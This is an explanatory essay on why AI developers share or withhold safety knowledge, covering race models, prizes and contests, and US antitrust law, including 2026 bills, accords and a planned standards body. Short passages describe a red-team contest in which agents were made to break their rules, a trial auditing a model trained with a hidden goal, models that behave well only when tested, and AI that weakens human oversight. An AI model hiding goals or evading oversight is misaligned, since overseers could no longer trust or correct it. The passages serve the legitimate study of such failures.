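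| | b = 3.3 | b = 6.6, after a subsidy | b = 3.3, with a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger they find | 15% | 30% | 25%, about a third of them privately |
| Other laboratories that report one | 23% | 47% | 27%, all publicly |
| Chance that a public warning comes from an advanced laboratory | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | 50% | 100% | 8% |
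| Change in accident probability over all evaluations (percentage points) | −0.035 | +0.070 | −0.130 |

The third row stays at 60% throughout, so an official who tracked only which laboratories issued warnings could miss that a subsidy had intensified the race. A small subsidy can still be worthwhile, because a laboratory ignores the harm an accident would do to others. Without an outside reward, warnings always lower the risk in this model, because a laboratory issues one only if it expects to be safer itself. Compulsory public warnings would lead to more pursuit, because the rival would know that 70% of senders were advanced and would chase every sender.

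The confidential channel works only if the rival learns nothing from it. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange doesn't meet that condition, because its members are competitors who have agreed to tell each other about dangerous capabilities, among other things. A government agency or a neutral coordinator would fit the model better, provided it didn't leak. Ding's numbers are illustrative and his model has only two laboratories, but the basic argument doesn't depend on either. It requires advanced laboratories to lose more when rivals chase them, which is likely unless they are so far ahead that the rivals would give up.

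### Gan's argument for publishing capability findings

Ding's rival speeds up because it fears falling behind. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks what would happen if no company could get ahead because they all immediately published everything they discovered about making models more capable.

His model follows three companies from when AI automates machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

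Gan calculates how much safer an extra month would have to make the world before a company would accept the delay. He measures this in cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over time. For a company in a race, the threshold is

**Nr + κ(N − 1)π**

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%. If the companies chose one speed together, they would accept the month for just 0.25%.

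Immediate publication has the same effect as choosing together. The second term disappears because no company can get a head start. The first term falls from Nr to r because each company's research now speeds up all three equally. Each company therefore considers all of the resulting danger instead of a third of it.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
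|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed, but findings stay private | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One speed for all, or full and immediate publication | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The direction of the result is more believable than its size. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the value of a head start so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The companies in his model also earn nothing from customers along the way, which helps explain why they would nearly stop research.

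Publication would have to be complete and immediate, and Gan acknowledges that real releases are neither. In his model, each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If Google DeepMind's six-month embargo gave it a six-month lead, its odds would rise almost 1.6-fold, and much of the race would return. Research that companies never published would have a similar effect. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings without publishing their own. Criminals could read them too. An agreement to publish capability findings would therefore be dangerous unless nearly everyone kept to it, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company was withholding findings.

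In Gan's model, a shared alignment breakthrough would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but competition would offset part of the gain. Making safety research 25% more productive for every company would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to the same speed. But they respond by going faster, so it falls only to 66%.

### Prizes, grants and shared tests

Cryptographers solved part of this problem with competitions that rewarded teams for publishing good designs and breaking bad ones. Several alignment schemes have used parts of this approach, but none has yet used all of it.

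In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes for ways to make an AI model's answers reflect the information it has learned, even when people can't check them. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000. The organisers judged each proposal by trying to think of a case in which it would fail. Cryptographers search for attacks on a cipher in a similar way, but the entrants had little reason to attack one another's ideas. None of the proposals solved the problem, so companies had no winning method to adopt.

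Governments have mostly offered grants for alignment research. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million with Anthropic among its backers. Grants pay for new work that companies may not want to fund, and they suit a field with few finished designs to compare. But a grant committee has to pick promising projects in advance, whereas NIST could choose a cipher after researchers had tried to break the candidates.

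Shared benchmarks test every model on the same questions, which makes comparison easy. But a developer can train its model to do well on those questions without making it safer elsewhere. A cipher designer couldn't prepare this way, because attackers were free to invent new methods.

A public contest in 2025, run by the security company Gray Swan AI with the UK institute, did let people invent attacks. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. As a test, it was much closer to the AES competition. But the agents ran on commercial models, and the makers hadn't published how they trained them. A company whose model did badly could see that a rival's had done better, but couldn't learn why.

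In March 2025, Anthropic described a trial of the test suggested earlier for models that behave well only when people are testing them. It trained a hidden goal into a model, and four teams looked for it. Three found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not. The result suggests that companies holding such a contest would have to give rivals, or at least a neutral judge, access that they normally refuse.

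An organiser could avoid some of this by asking entrants to demonstrate their methods on a model that anyone can download. Each entrant would publish its method, other teams would try to make the trained model misbehave, and the organiser would repeat the training on a second model to check that the method wasn't tuned to the first. The prize would have to be far larger than those offered so far. A few thousand dollars can persuade a student to write up an idea, but a company that expects a method to bring in $50 million of sales will publish it only for a reward on that scale or, like the AES entrants, for a customer that trusts only published designs.

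## Antitrust law and the 2026 agreements among AI developers

A developer that wants to share a safety method with a rival must also consider competition (antitrust) law. Courts have long been suspicious of agreements between competitors, including those that companies defend on safety grounds. In September 2026 the leading AI developers publicly disagreed about how far they could cooperate without special permission.

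### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Some are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering the companies' reasons. These normally include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm.

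*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to AI developers. If two developers agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, they would probably break the law even if they spent the extra money on safety research. If they tested each other's models for jailbreaks, a court would probably consider how the tests affected customers and competition.

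Exchanging information can also be illegal, because companies that know each other's plans can stop competing without making a formal agreement. Future prices and release dates are among the riskiest things to share. A list of jailbreaks is much safer, provided it doesn't include release dates or other commercial plans.

A company acting alone does not violate Section 1. A developer that simply publishes an alignment method has made no agreement with anyone, so the law is little obstacle to publication, which is how most such methods have spread so far.

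The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can all sue, and customers who win can collect three times their losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an illegal agreement cost a million subscribers $5 a month each for a year, or $60 million in total. A company could then owe them $180 million. If its lawyers estimated a 2% chance of that, the expected cost would be $3.6 million. Sharing was worth $3 million more than withholding in the first section's worked example, so adding $3.6 million to c, the cost of sharing, would reverse the decision.

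### How risky each form of cooperation is

Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation if anyone challenged it. He doesn't grade the options, but his analysis suggests roughly this order:

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident records | Low | Past failures reveal little about prices or future products |
| Testing each other's released models | Low | Anyone can already use the models |
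| Exchanging alignment methods | Low to moderate | Defensible unless the exchange also reveals product plans |
| Writing common safety standards | Low to moderate | The rule of reason normally applies, but a standard can shut out competitors |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | Moderate | The tester may work out what its rival is about to sell |
| Pausing development together | High | It looks like an agreement to restrict output |

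The antitrust risk of a joint pause depends on how the companies arrange it. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop similar work whenever one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. If a statute requires the pause, obeying it is not a conspiracy. A contract between the companies carries the most risk. If each company instead separately promised an outside auditor to stop when told to, the arrangement would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work.

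Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause is unlikely to hold unless the companies commit to it, check on one another and penalise cheating, but that all of these help to prove that they made an illegal agreement.

Good intentions might not protect the developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient toward an AI pause because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. That distinction is reasonable, but the engineers could have made much the same argument about people who cross a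 bridge without having hired its engineers.

### Two laws that already protect cooperation

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act has protected joint research since 1984. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. The Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their venture owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit, and may recover their legal fees if they win. In the example above, paying $60 million instead of $180 million would cut the expected cost from $3.6 million to $1.2 million, which would make sharing worthwhile again.

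The law covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks it would probably protect developers that designed jailbreak tests together or exchanged benchmarks, and an agreement to exchange alignment methods looks similar. But the companies need a contract, so engineers who share information informally might not qualify. The law also excludes agreements that restrict output, so it doesn't cover a joint pause.

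The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by exempting some exchanges from antitrust law. Companies may share signs of a cyberattack and defensive measures, and may help each other prevent or investigate an attack. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that the exemption already covers some AI safety research. It probably applies more clearly to information about an attempt to steal a model than to information about a model that deceives its own developer.

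Congress wrote the 2015 Act to last ten years. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for a few months. The sponsors of a new AI bill still treated it as current law in July 2026, but a company planning a permanent exchange can't count on Congress renewing it in time.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would create a similar exemption for AI. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The announcement from Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), emphasises distillation attacks, in which a foreign company trains a low-cost imitation of an American model on that model's answers.

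The bill would let companies and other organisations outside the federal government exchange information or assistance, including software, data and staff. It covers six risks:

- theft or hostile use of AI by certain foreign governments or organisations they control;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
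- AI that substantially weakens people's ability to oversee it, control it or shut it down;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these dangers;
- unauthorised access to a model that creates such a risk or benefits one of those governments.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to show that it had more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for security. The bill defines "exclusively" to allow only an insubstantial part of the action to have another purpose. A company that received information would be protected only if it used the information for security and had reasonable internal controls on other uses.

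The bill would exempt both information exchanges and joint pauses from antitrust law. For information exchanges, it would keep price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolising, boycotting and sharing price or cost information illegal, but it does not repeat this list for joint pauses. Companies planning a pause would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned limits, but would not need its approval. The department would have to keep the notice confidential, so customers might not know that the companies had agreed to slow down. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove their good faith, or if their actions were likely to increase the overall risk.

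The bill does not mention alignment, but its fourth risk includes deceptive or evasive activity involving the AI itself, so a method for catching a model that hides its intentions would probably qualify. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, because customers will pay for that too, as they did with training from human feedback. A company could hardly use such a method to make its model more controllable without also gaining a commercial benefit, and a court would have to decide whether that benefit was insubstantial.

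A court would judge an exchange outside the exemption under existing law, usually by the rule of reason, so the exchange would not automatically be illegal. The bill would not require anyone to share anything, so a developer could still keep a valuable method secret.

Supporters hoped to pass the exemption as part of the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported the attempt on 16 September. A day earlier, Claims Journal had cited an unnamed source as saying that the exemption was already in the bill, but gave it little chance of passing before the end of the year. The exemption was still not law by mid-October. According to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, the full House had by then passed its version of the defence bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's.

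### Amodei's request and the subscribers' lawsuit

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause its development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow work on the most advanced systems so that researchers could better understand the dangers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

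Amodei expected antitrust trouble. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he wanted the government to mediate the discussions or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said on 15 September, at the briefing where he cited airlines as a precedent, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

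Airlines do not use their pool of incident records to discuss fares or agree to fly less. The pool is therefore a legal precedent for exchanging incident records, and probably information about flaws, under existing law, but not for a joint slowdown, which would be more like airlines agreeing to cancel flights. OpenAI could be right that it needs no waiver for safety testing, and Amodei could also be right to want one before discussing a slowdown.

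Three days after Lehane spoke, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow their progress, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

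The subscribers have to show an agreement. Four executives praising the same idea in public may not be enough, since courts have refused to treat competitors' parallel behaviour alone as an agreement. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work might help the subscribers prove that the companies were talking, but talking about safety tests is different from promising to slow down. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because defending against it is expensive and lawyers may advise against harmless meetings too.

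### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Donald Trump signed an accord with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Its main commitments are that each company would set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The standards also include protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

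The accord does not oblige anyone to share safety knowledge. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it is voluntary and creates no binding rules, although Trump called it "morally binding". Auditors would report their findings to each company's own board, and none of the reported commitments provides for sharing them with competitors. An auditor that worked for several developers might notice the same flaw in all their models, much as analysts found a common cause for airlines' false terrain warnings. But it would need the companies' permission to tell them about one another's problems.

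Trump also planned a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort. The accord allows its steps to be made law later, so sharing could still be added.

### The planned Standards Authority

Five days before the signing, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have done so by early December.

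Hassabis had proposed something similar in July, modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled because a draft executive order lacked support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's story, adds that Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed it and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

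The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and define how companies should carry out their existing promises. The companies had not settled whether it would test models itself or who could join, and its enforcement powers were unclear.

So far the Authority does not require anyone to share anything either. Its incident rules are the most promising part of the plan, but competitors would learn nothing from the reports if the Authority kept them to itself. If it removed the names and sent the lessons to every developer, it could do for AI some of what the airlines' data pool does. None of the published plans includes exchanging alignment methods.

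The comparison with FINRA also has a legal weakness. Most American brokerage firms have to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. Without such supervision, the Authority's rules would be an agreement between competitors. Courts would probably uphold rules on testing under the rule of reason, but a rule that delayed a competitor's release would be much harder to defend.

### The fear of a cartel

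Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies writing them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Trump administration made a similar complaint in October, calling the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. It presumably meant that the companies wanted protection from new competitors.

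The worry is reasonable, because a company that is ahead has a lot to gain if everyone agrees to slow down, and Google can afford expensive safety tests more easily than a start-up can. Standards can also exclude a rival without naming it. For example, a company that releases open weights could not fully comply with a rule that developers must monitor how people use their models, because anyone can download its model and run it privately. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the Authority's first round of evaluations, but its standards could apply to them later.

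Supporters of the Schiff–Banks bill argue that its antitrust exemption is limited. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) quotes Gale Slater of the think tank American Compass, who accepts that exchanges between rivals can harm competition but considers the exemption well designed to minimise that danger. Victims could still sue over anything the exemption does not cover. Small companies and outside researchers could also use it, because it is not restricted to frontier developers.

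These safeguards address the cartel charge fairly well for flaws and incident records, since telling a rival about a jailbreak does not reduce output or raise prices. The safeguards are weaker for joint pauses, which could reduce output and raise prices, and customers might not find out about them. The bill also would not require large developers to include small ones, so a start-up could still be the last to learn of a shared flaw, as DigitalOcean was with Meltdown. Open membership would help the Authority legally as well as politically, since the 2004 law protects only standards bodies with open and balanced procedures.

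### An exemption or official guidance

Felstead and many antitrust specialists see a role for government agencies as well as Congress. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on cooperation between competitors, with safe harbours for groups with no more than 20% of a market and for research projects with at least three independent rivals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have been too dominant to benefit from either. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and have since asked the public about replacing them.

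In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' answers to its questions about AI companies agreeing to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought that guidance would be easier to correct than a law if the technology changed. A third said that developers had shown they would not put safety first, and wanted the government to regulate AI directly. The answers were anonymous and the Chamber did not say how many people replied, so they are informed opinion rather than a representative poll.

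The experts were also answering a question about slowing releases, the riskiest form of cooperation, so their objections are weaker evidence against a narrow exemption for exchanging information about flaws or alignment methods. Schnabel and Crane (2026) support the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, arguing that antitrust law should not discourage legitimate work on security risks. Schnabel has a stake in the argument because he runs the Law Reform Institute, which drafted an earlier version of the proposal in 2025.

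Guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the subscribers' lawsuit, and a new administration can withdraw it. The exemption might not have stopped the suit either, because companies would have to prove in court that they qualified, which could take years. Existing law already seems to give companies a lot of room to share flaws and incident records. The Frontier Model Forum's members share jailbreaks without a special exemption, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025.

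Developers that remain worried could describe a specific exchange to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states how the department would probably respond. Several of the Chamber's experts recommended this, and one asked that the agencies answer promptly. A letter about pooling incident records would give the companies some reassurance but would not settle whether they may also agree to slow down.
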